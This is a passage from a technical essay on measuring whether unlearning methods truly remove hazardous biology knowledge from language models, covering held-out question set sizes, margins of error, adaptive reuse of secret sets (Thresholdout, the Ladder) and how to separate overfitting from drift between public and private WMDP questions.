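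Some suitable tests already exist. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. Virologists wrote and checked the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that infect people. Developers use both tests to measure what a model can do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored 52% on the virology test, compared with 21.1% for human experts. The same limited search found no score on either test for a model with knowledge removed.

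The difficulty of these tests may be one reason. Zephyr-7B and similar small models would probably score so low on the virology test before unlearning that their scores could hardly fall further. A stronger model would give a clearer result. The test would also measure the ability to give good advice about a failed experiment, which WMDP mostly doesn't measure and which a model can keep after forgetting many published facts.

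Outside teams have started to do this kind of testing on models trained on biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) presents separate tests of whether the model can still learn to handle such sequences, predict the effects of mutations and predict virulence. These tasks have no answer options to guess from, but they don't apply to language models.

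AI companies may have unpublished results. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it measured success. A developer could have published such results since then.

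## How large must a held-out set be, and how often can it be used?

Hazard questions are slow and expensive to write, so the owner of a held-out set needs to know the smallest number that will work. About a hundred can expose a method that only makes a model fail the public questions. Detecting a gap of five points takes about 670 questions, or twice that if the error in the public score is also counted. The set also becomes less useful each time a team adjusts its method in response to a score on it.

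### The margin of error of one score

A model's score depends partly on which questions the writers happened to choose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the writers could have drawn on. The model has a true accuracy on the whole pool, and its score on the sample is an estimate. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

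$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy as a fraction and $n$ is the number of questions. The estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31% on WMDP's public biology questions. At that accuracy, a score on the 122 private questions would have a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. The margin for the 1,273 public questions is about 2.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The accuracy $p$ affects the margin much less, since $p(1-p)$ only varies between 0.19 and 0.25 for accuracies from 25% to 64%.

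The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Three questions about the rye loaf's oven temperature tell the bakery little more than one, because the model will probably get all three right or all three wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for questions in the same group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i<j} d_{g,i}\,d_{g,j}$$

Here $d_{g,i}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $g$ minus the average score on the whole set, and the sum covers every pair of questions in the same group. If the answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. A 50% increase would widen the margin on the 122 private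 questions from 8 points to 12. To apply the correction, the owner has to record which questions share a fact or a source paper.

The margins here are minimums. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The problem may be milder for WMDP, because the standard procedure uses the probabilities of the answer letters directly, which avoids the variation from sampling written answers.

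### Detecting a gap between private and public scores

Suppose that a method has overfitted, so that a model with 31% on the public questions has a true accuracy of 36% on private ones. The owner wants a good chance of noticing this, without raising too many false alarms when no gap exists. The usual convention is an 80% chance of detection (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the owner treats the public score as exact, the number of private questions needed is

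$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.214}{0.05^2} \approx 670$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 sets the power, and $\delta$ is the gap to detect.

But the public score has a margin of error too, and accounting for the error from its 1,273 questions raises the requirement to about 1,400. The table gives the smallest gap, in percentage points, that sets of different sizes can detect with 80% power.

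| Private questions | 95% margin | Smallest gap, public score exact | Smallest gap, error of 1,273 public questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 8.2 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| 255 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 670 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 1,400 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

With 1,273 public questions, a gap smaller than about 3.6 points could not be reliably detected even with an unlimited number of private questions.

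Splitting the existing biology questions in half doesn't solve the problem either. Each half has about 636 questions, so comparing scores on the two halves can reliably detect only gaps of 7.3 points or more. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,340 questions in each half, or 2,680 in total, which is more than twice as many as WMDP has in biology.

A small set can still catch a large failure. If a method lowered the public score to 31% by teaching the model to fail the published questions, and the model still scored 50% on private ones, a set of 122 private questions would detect the gap about 98% of the time.

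All these figures account only for random sampling error. They are calculated as if both sets were drawn at random from the same pool, but the 122 sensitive questions were not chosen that way.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because much of the sampling error cancels out. If the sample contains many easy questions, for example, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes.

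Suppose two versions of the bakery's model answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 25 right, the first alone gets another 10 right, and the second alone gets another 5, so they score 35% and 30%. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the five-point difference has a standard error of 6.6 points. A paired comparison, which uses only the 15 questions where the models disagree, reduces the standard error to 3.8 points.

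Miller writes the general relation as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. With a correlation of 0.5, telling a model at 31% from one at 26% takes about 640 shared questions. If each model answered a different set, it would take about 1,280 questions for each. In Miller's own example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for a new test.

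Pairing may save less with unlearned models. If two models guess independently, they agree only by chance, so their correlation is near zero and pairing gains almost nothing. If both models answer every question with the same letter, their scores match exactly, however much biology each still knows. Pairing also can't help measure the gap between public and private accuracy, because the two sets contain different questions.

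Scoring the probability that the model assigns to the right letter, instead of checking whether that letter came first, also gets more information from each question. Miller calculates that on a true/false test whose questions vary evenly in difficulty, counting only the top answer triples the variance, so scoring probabilities would need a third as many questions. Xiao and colleagues already score WMDP this way. But an average probability doesn't show how often an attacker who took the model's first choice would be right.

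When a model writes out its answers, they can also vary from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers to each question can then reveal differences several times smaller. The standard WMDP procedure doesn't have this problem, but unlearning itself is partly random. RMU, for example, starts from a random direction. A larger question set won't reduce the resulting variation, so a team also needs to train and score several unlearned copies of the model.

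### Choosing the best of many runs

Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 31%, and reports the one with the lowest score. On 1,273 questions, the scores will scatter around 31% with a standard error of 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.9 standard errors below the true accuracy, so the team will report about 28.6%. The table shows the average bias, in percentage points, for different numbers of equally good runs.

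| Runs compared | Standard errors below the truth | Bias on 1,273 questions | Bias on 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 10.6 |

The bias depends more on the number of questions than on the number of runs. Increasing the runs from 20 to 1,000 adds less than two points to the bias on the large set, while cutting the set to 200 questions more than doubles the bias.

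In practice, the errors are correlated because all the versions come from the same original model and answer the same questions. If the errors of any two versions have correlation $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With a correlation of 0.75, the 2.4-point bias falls to 1.2 points. The bias is also smaller when the versions differ in quality, since the lowest score is then more likely to belong to a version that really is better.

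Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set inflates scores in ordinary machine learning. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. In each trial, they trained 30 configurations of a model and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set. The inflation was usually small. For 20 of the 24 pairs of model type and benchmark in their main results, it was less than the score's ordinary variation between trials. On the image benchmarks, both ways of choosing gave the same test score in over 40% of trials, nearly always because they picked the same configuration. The way of choosing hardly changed the ranking of the models.

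Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it and discloses it. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but less so for deciding whether to release a model, when a developer needs to measure how much hazardous knowledge remains, not just whether the model scores better than a rival. Choosing the lowest score always makes the method look safer, whereas ordinary variation raises a score as often as it lowers it. The rankings also held because all the models had the same amount of tuning. Even on the full biology set, a new method tuned over 100 runs gains almost a point on an equally good one tuned over 20.

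### Why a secret set wears out

A team can compare many models on one held-out set if it fixes the list of models in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every model at once, then limits the error of all the scores together. With 1,273 questions and 20 models, every score is within 5.1 points of its true value with 95% probability. With 1,000 models, that margin rises only to 6.5 points.

The bound fails when a team uses one score to decide what to submit next. In the post *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) explains that the next model then depends on the held-out questions, even if the team has never read them. Releasing scores can therefore be enough to make a secret set lose its value.

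Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how fast this can happen with a deliberate attack. If the bakery keeps 1,273 secret true/false statements and will mark any answer sheet, someone who knows nothing about baking can hand in 100 random sheets and keep those that score at least half. For each statement, they then take the majority answer among the kept sheets. Each kept sheet agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final sheet would score about 56%, although the same person would get 50% on new statements. Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions.

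Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result from an ordinary-looking analysis. They generated 10,000 random variables unrelated to the labels. They picked 500 whose correlations with the labels looked good on both the training data and the held-out data, and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

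An unlearning team keeps changes that lower the score rather than raise it. It also submits whole models, not lists of answers, so it will usually exploit the questions' quirks much more slowly than a deliberate attacker. But the number of scores can grow very large. The ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

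The safest remedy is to use a fresh set of questions for every submission. But the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of submissions, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. Twenty submissions with 670 questions each would need 13,400 questions, nearly four times the size of WMDP. In 2015, researchers proposed two ways to reuse one set more safely.

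### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout limits what each score reveals. Dwork and colleagues call their main version Thresholdout. For a hazard benchmark, the public questions could take the place of its training data, and it would work like this:

1. The owner chooses a threshold, such as four points, and a budget $B$, the number of large gaps to report.
2. For each submitted model, the owner works out the gap between its public and private accuracy, and compares it with the threshold plus some random noise.
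3. If the gap is smaller, the owner returns the public score. The team learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the owner returns the private score with random noise added, and takes one off the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the owner stops answering.

The noise hides the effect of any single question, so a team can't gradually work out which questions its model got right. Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay accurate if the private set has at least

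$$n = O\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

questions. Here $m$ is the number of submissions, $\tau$ is the largest acceptable error and $\beta$ is the chance that any answer exceeds it. The $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. Because $m$ appears only inside logarithms, submissions that show no large gap cost very little. Large gaps cost more, and Hardt gives the rough rule that the permitted number of uses grows as the square of the set's size.

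With 20 submissions, a five-point error, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one large gap, the constants in the proof require about 4.5 million questions. The private biology set's 122 questions therefore cannot be assumed to support 122 squared, or about 15,000, uses. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. With looser settings and 10,000 held-out data points, their method still prevented overfitting in the random-variable experiment.

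A set as small as 122 questions would also use up the budget quickly, because chance alone would produce a gap of more than four points in over a third of honest submissions. A private set that is harder or easier than the public one would use it up even faster.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards in competitions. Competitors there try to lower an error rate, and hazard accuracy would take its place here:

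1. The owner chooses a step size $\eta$, such as three points.
2. The owner scores each new model on the private questions.
3. If the score is lower than the best so far by more than the step, the owner publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the owner repeats the previous best score.

A team therefore gets no feedback on small changes, which are the most likely to be due to luck. As the score falls from 64% to 25% in three-point steps, the board can show at most about 13 new scores, however many models the team submits.

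For a published score $R_t$ after $t$ submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that

$$\Pr\left\{\left|\min_{i\le t} R_D(f_i) - R_t\right| > \varepsilon + \eta\right\} \le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

$R_D(f_i)$ is the true score of model $i$, so the left side is the chance that the score on the board differs from the best true score by more than $\varepsilon + \eta$. With a well-chosen step, the error shrinks roughly as the cube root of the number of questions and grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The guarantee is still far too loose for WMDP. With 1,273 questions, 20 submissions and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 28 points.

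The design works much better in practice than this worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 secret labels. The usual system, which reports every score, became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size by testing whether a new model beats the old one by more than one standard error in a paired comparison. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does honest competitors little harm.

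A team can weaken the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Revealing scores only for new records protects a held-out set less when each model receives several scores, because a model can then set a record in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks that each report five to ten scores. In one version, the attacker saw the full set of scores for any model that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. In 95% of trials, this attack produced a model that ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall average, the rate was 49%.

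These attacks took thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development runs into the problem. They cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. An unlearning benchmark needs at least two scores, one for hazardous knowledge and one for general knowledge, but an owner who also reported a score for each of the six biology topics would reveal more about the held-out questions than necessary.

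### A rule for a hazard set

Neither guarantee is usable with a thousand questions, but we can take sensible limits from both designs. The owner of a private hazard set could divide it at random into a scoring set and a reserve, keeping questions about the same fact together. Teams would tune on the public questions and could request a small, fixed number of scores on the scoring set, perhaps five each. The owner would count requests across all teams, because researchers read each other's papers and build on methods that scored well.

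With 600 scoring questions, the standard error of a score near 31% is about two percentage points. The owner could round scores to the nearest three points and report a new one only if it beat the team's previous best by at least three points. Rounding alone is not enough, because Blum and Hardt's attack still works when the owner rounds to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about four points on 600 questions. The limit on submissions and the minimum improvement provide most of the protection.

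The Ladder can't supply the final result, because it never reports the score of a model that fails to beat the record. A developer needs a particular model's true score, especially if it is bad, and the reserve is meant to provide it. Teams would first freeze their methods, and the owner would then open the reserve once and score all the finished models together. No team could react to another's result, and the models could be compared on the same questions. The owner would report the final scores unrounded, with their margins of error.

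Somebody also has to run the models and keep private questions secure, which is a separate problem. A team working alone can follow most of the same rule with public questions by setting some aside and scoring the model on them once.

### What the reserve costs

WMDP's 3,668 questions cost over $200,000, or at least $55 each. At that price, a reserve of 670 questions would cost about $37,000 and one of 1,400 about $76,000. Biology questions may cost more than the average, and writing more questions later would mean paying again for experts, checking and legal review.

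The owner could avoid the expense by reserving questions that already exist, but researchers then couldn't tune on them. Reserving half of the public biology questions would widen the margin of error on a tuning score from 2.5 points to 3.6. That would make it harder to tell two good settings apart, though not much harder to see whether a method works at all. Losing the questions would do more harm to methods that need them to train on, such as Thaker and colleagues' classifier.

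Holding harmless questions in reserve only delays their use for tuning. Once the owner has tested with them and published the results, they can join the public set and improve tuning. Sensitive questions cannot be published and reused this way, so an owner with a limited budget would do better to build most of the reserve from publishable questions and keep a smaller sensitive set to check for large failures on the more dangerous material.

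## How can overfitting be told apart from a held-out set that is simply different?

Suppose an unlearned model scores 31% on the public questions and 38% on the private ones. The developers may have fitted their method to the public questions, or the private questions may be easier or cover topics that the forget corpus hardly mentions. To find out which, the owner of the questions also has to score the original model, and preferably some unlearned models that nobody tuned on either set. These explanations are easier still to tell apart if the owner assigned the questions to the two sets at random.

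A difference between the sets that changes scores without any overfitting is called drift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separated the two when they rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks. Adapted to hazard accuracy, their formula is

$$A_{\text{priv}} - A_{\text{pub}} = (T_{\text{pub}} - A_{\text{pub}}) + (T_{\text{priv}} - T_{\text{pub}}) + (A_{\text{priv}} - T_{\text{priv}})$$

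$A$ is the score on the questions in a set. $T$ is the accuracy the model would have on every question that the same writers could have produced in the same way. The first bracket is mainly overfitting, which makes the public score too low. The middle bracket is drift, and the last is chance variation in which private questions the writers produced. Adding more questions shrinks the last bracket but does not reduce the drift.

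### Where drift comes from

Drift can raise the private score, which looks like overfitting, or lower it, which hides overfitting. The table gives a typical case of each for the bakery that wants its model to forget a secret rye loaf.

| Source of drift | How the private questions differ | Private score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | They ask about rarer facts, such as the humidity of the proving room | Lower |
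| Topic mix | More of them concern cakes, which the forget corpus hardly mentions | Higher |
| Hazard level | They ask for the recipe itself, while the corpus contains only background | Higher, if the model knew the recipe |
| Wording | The right option is more often the longest | Higher |
| Harmless questions | They leave out items like "What is yeast?" | Lower |
| Date of the knowledge | They cover a change to the recipe made after the model's training | Lower |

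An owner who withholds the most sensitive questions creates several of these differences on purpose. Reviewers pick the private questions for their hazard level, so the private set will be more hazardous than the public one. It will probably also contain fewer harmless questions and more from the topics that worry reviewers most. Sensitive facts may be rarer in open papers, which would make them harder for the original model and less likely to appear in the forget corpus. The first effect lowers the private score and the second raises it, so the owner can't predict whether it will be higher or lower than the public score.

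A difference in topic mix is the easiest source of a gap to correct. Suppose that after unlearning, the bakery's model gets 27% on questions about bread and 45% on questions about cakes. If 80% of the public questions are about bread and the rest are about cakes, the public score is 30.6%. If the private set is half bread and half cakes, its score is 36%. This gap of more than five points involves no overfitting, and it disappears if the bakery gives each topic the same weight in both scores. To do this for a real hazard set, the owner has to label every question by topic and have enough questions on each topic.

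### Scoring the original model on both sets

Differences in difficulty usually show up in the model's scores before unlearning. Suppose a model falls from 64% to 31% on the public questions and from 52% to 31% on the private ones. The drop is 33 points on the public set and 21 on the private set because the original model knew less of the private material, not because unlearning worked less well on it.

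A simple model of guessing gives a fairer comparison. If the model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

With $a_0$ and $a_1$ as the accuracy before and after unlearning, the share of the knowledge removed is

$$R = \frac{k_0 - k_1}{k_0} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - 0.25}$$

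In the example, the removed share is 33/39, or 85%, on the public questions and 21/27, or 78%, on the private ones. If unlearning had also removed 85% of the private knowledge, the private score would have been 29.2% instead of 31%. The evidence for overfitting is therefore a difference of less than two points of accuracy, which is well within the sampling error of a small private set.

The calculation assumes that unlearning removes each known fact with the same probability, however well the model knew it. Unlearning could instead weaken all facts by a similar amount, so that the model first loses the facts it knew least well. If the strength of the model's knowledge follows a bell curve, the public scores then imply a private score of 27.6%, leaving 3.4 points unexplained. A difference in difficulty can shift scores this way. In Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the best model scored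 2.9 points lower on the new test set and a much weaker one scored 12.5 points lower, yet both drops equal about 0.45 standard deviations on a bell curve. An owner should probably calculate the expected private score both ways, and suspect overfitting only if the actual score is clearly above both.

The removed share is too noisy to use when the original model scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. If a model falls from 30% to 27%, the removed share is 60%, but on a set of 122 questions, one more correct answer after unlearning would lower that share by 16 percentage points. If the model had started at 64%, one more correct answer would lower the share by only two points.

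The correction also misses differences that affect only the unlearned model. In the example with bread and cakes, the original model might have scored 60% on both topics. The removed shares would then be 84% on the public questions and 69% on the private ones, even though the method was not overfitted, because the forget corpus covered bread better than cakes.

An owner also shouldn't choose private questions to make the original model's score match its score on the public set. Suppose the model scores 64% on the public set but gets only 520 of 1,000 draft private questions right, and the owner discards questions it got wrong until the two scores match. By the guessing formula, 360 of the 520 correct answers came from knowledge and 160 from lucky guesses. About 812 questions remain, so the share answered from knowledge is 44%, compared with 52% on the public set. The private set is therefore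 harder for the model, even though the scores are equal. The owner can avoid this mistake by using one model to select questions and a different one to check their difficulty.

### When a perfect method should score above 25%

The formula treats 25% as the score of a model that has lost everything it should lose. That is too low for a set that includes harmless questions. If a share $h$ of the questions is harmless and the model gets a share $q$ of those right, the expected floor is

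$$\text{floor} = 0.25 + h\,(q - 0.25)$$

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* put the floor near 30% for WMDP's cybersecurity questions by assuming that Gemma 2 9B would do no better on the harmless questions than its 58% on the whole set. This assumption is cautious, since the harmless questions tend to be basic ones about everyday commands. The model answered all three published examples correctly. If it answered every harmless question correctly, the floor would be 37%.

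| Share of harmless questions | Floor if the model gets 58% of them right | Floor if it gets all of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 26.7% | 28.8% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| 15.6% (20 of 128) | 30.2% | 36.7% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 43.8% |

The method proposed in that study left the model with an overall score of 37%, which could mean that the method removed all the hazardous knowledge and kept all the harmless knowledge, or that it left some of the hazardous knowledge in place. The share of harmless questions is also uncertain, because a sample of 128 is consistent with anything from about 10% to 23%. That puts the floor between 28% and 33% on the cautious assumption, and between 33% and 42% if the model gets every harmless question right.

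A difference in floors can completely hide overfitting. Suppose the public set has a floor of 30%, but the private set has a floor of 25% because reviewers chose only hazardous questions for it. A perfect method would score five points lower on the private set. A method that scores 30% on both looks free of overfitting but has left some hazardous knowledge in the model. In the earlier example, raising the public floor to 30% increases the removed share on the public set from 85% to 97%, which widens the gap with the private set from 7 points to 19.

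Reporting harmless questions separately solves this, but experts would have to rate every question in both sets. The count of 20 applies only to cybersecurity, so the biology questions would need a similar check before anyone adjusted that floor.

Careless wording can raise the floor much further. The same study found that Gemma 2 9B could answer well over 63% of TOFU's multiple-choice questions correctly without having been trained on the invented authors they concern, so the study dropped the questions the model could guess. The floor for such a test should be the score of a model that never learned the material, which may be far above chance.

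### TRIAGE and questions of unequal difficulty

TRIAGE, the evaluation framework that Ataee and Triantafillou published in 2026, shows how much a comparison can depend on these corrections. It uses hazardous material, "adjacent" material from the same fields that the model should keep, and general material. For WMDP, the adjacent questions come from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security subjects. They are meant to show whether a method has damaged harmless knowledge close to its target but, as with public and private sets, two sets of questions may differ for reasons unrelated to the method.

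Much of TRIAGE measures changes inside the model, where question difficulty plays no part. For each weight, a measure called CoFi (Concept Fisher) averages the squared gradient of the model's loss over a body of text. The average is large when a small change to that weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts the text. If $\hat F$ is the list of these averages for the original model and $\hat F'$ the list for the unlearned one, the change is

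$$\Delta\text{CoFi} = \frac{\lVert \hat F - \hat F' \rVert}{\lVert \hat F \rVert} \times 100\%$$

With RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the change was 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on adjacent text and 0.24% on Wikipedia text. TRIAGE uses these changes to sort methods into four classes: those that do almost nothing, those that affect the target more than other text, those that affect adjacent text at least as much as the target, and those that damage general text too. RMU was the only method on this model that affected the target more than other text.

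Ataee and Triantafillou also compared losses in accuracy, and difficulty does affect that comparison. They require that the adjacent material contain nothing the developer wants removed, and that the original model score far enough above chance for a drop to show. They also check whether the model uses some of the same weights for the adjacent and hazardous texts. They do not require the questions to be equally difficult. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 57% on the hazard questions and 76% on the adjacent ones. In biology, the adjacent questions were easier than the hazardous ones for Llama-3.1-8B but harder for Zephyr-7B.

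They divide each drop in score by the original score, without first subtracting the score expected from guessing. A model that had lost all of both kinds of knowledge and guessed on both sets would therefore lose 56% of its hazard score and 67% of its adjacent score, making the adjacent knowledge seem more damaged.

Each figure in the table, calculated after subtracting chance, is the percentage lost on the hazard questions minus the percentage lost on the adjacent ones, so a higher figure means more selective forgetting. SimNPO and DPO are relatives of NPO, and Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU. The last four methods all collapsed the model's general ability. The table leaves out three methods that barely changed the model.

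| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | As published | Chance subtracted | Chance subtracted, larger adjacent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 21 | 45 | 58 |
| NPO | 13 | 28 | 27 |
| SimNPO | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 5 | 23 | 29 |
| DPO | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| LoKU+FILA | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| Gradient ascent | −2 | 13 | 4 |
| Gradient difference | −4 | 10 | 3 |
| SPUL | −4 | 10 | 4 |

RMU comes first every time. But subtracting chance also makes the four destructive methods look somewhat selective and puts them all above DPO, mainly because the adjacent set is so small. Judging by the published scores, it has only 40 biology and 20 computer security questions. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and SPUL all scored exactly 40% on the computer security part, probably because these models gave the same letter every time, which was right for eight of the 20 questions.

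Ataee and Triantafillou also report results on 410 questions from the same MMLU subjects, where the collapsed models score close to 28%. They don't give the original model's score on these questions, so the last column uses in its place a version that one method, ATU, left almost unchanged. In that column, three of the four destructive methods show almost no selectivity. LoKU+FILA still shows some, partly because its hazard score fell below 25%, which makes its removed share more than 100%. Adaptive-RMU moves from fourth place to second.

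Subtracting chance does not bring accuracy into line with the internal measurements. Across the twelve methods, the correlation between the two kinds of gap was −0.13 as published and stays close to zero after the correction. With DPO, for example, accuracy fell less on adjacent questions than on hazard questions, but the internal change was more than twice as large on adjacent text. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether CoFi detects damage that the questions miss or only changes that don't affect the answers.

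Their checks on the adjacent texts are also useful for anyone building a private set, because they show that two sets can look alike to a reader and still respond differently to unlearning. On MUSE-Books, a benchmark about removing passages of fiction, the texts to forget and the adjacent texts were closer in meaning than in any other benchmark tested. Yet on Zephyr-7B, the weights that mattered most for the texts to forget overlapped less with those for the adjacent texts than with those for Wikipedia.

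### What rebuilt test sets have shown

Recht and colleagues compared many image classifiers, because a classifier has no untuned "original" version to use in a before-and-after comparison. They collected new test images by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same large collection, and two of the researchers, both graduate students, took the place of the original labellers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period, and paid online workers labelled them.

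Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. If overfitting were the cause, newer models should have lost more, since researchers had spent longer tuning them on the same test images. In fact, the better models on the old test generally lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. The scores lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \cdot \text{old} - 72.7\% \;\;\text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.11 \cdot \text{old} - 20.2\% \;\;\text{(ImageNet)}$$

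Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. So scores fell by more than ten points on a test that was carefully built to match the original.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of this drift to a statistical bias. The team behind the new ImageNet set had estimated how recognisable each image was from a small number of workers' judgements, then used these estimates to match the new set to the old one. When only a few workers judge an image, a high score is often partly due to chance, so the chosen images were less recognisable than estimated. After correcting for this bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points that models had lost on average remained unexplained. An owner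 who discards private questions to match the original model's score makes the same kind of mistake.

Language models provide clearer examples of overfitting. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems resembling the public benchmark GSM8k. They matched the two sets on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of the answers. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 13 points in the first version of the paper and up to 8 in a later one. The leading models' scores fell little or not at all. Greater difficulty therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, since harder problems should have lowered the leading models' scores too, though by less. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to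 the text of the public problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) went further in checking that two sets were alike. In *Benchmark Inflation*, they wrote a replacement for the questions about common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They call such a set a retro-holdout, since they made it after the original was already public. They applied four tests to it:

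- Models trained before TruthfulQA came out should find both sets equally difficult.
- The questions in the two sets should be about as similar in meaning to each other as questions within one set.
- A classifier should be unable to learn which set a question came from.
- People should be unable to pick out the new questions.

They compared newer models on the two sets only after that. Some of the twenty models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The tests don't prove that the sets are the same, because a real difference is easy to miss with few questions. A set of questions selected for being sensitive should fail at least the last test if the selection worked.

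The later evidence is mixed in the same way. In 2026, Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on a test set usually inflated scores very little, consistent with the ImageNet results. GSM1k and the retro-holdout mostly detect models that have seen the questions in training, which is a different problem from tuning on a test set. Unlearning methods that train directly on the benchmark's questions, such as EvoMU, are closer to this second case. Nobody seems to have rebuilt WMDP in a comparable way.

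### Remedies and what they cost

The best way to tell overfitting from a difference between the sets is to split the questions at random before publishing any, then keep one half hidden. The halves will differ only by chance, provided that questions about the same fact stay together. Recht and colleagues describe this as the cleaner test, with one half kept hidden for years, but they knew of no such split for either of their benchmarks. The owner of a hazard benchmark would first remove the sensitive questions and then split the rest. A gap in scores between the published and hidden halves would point to overfitting. A further gap between the hidden half and the sensitive questions would show drift, or forgetting that doesn't extend to the more dangerous material. WMDP's questions are already public, so its owner would have to write new ones and accept some drift.

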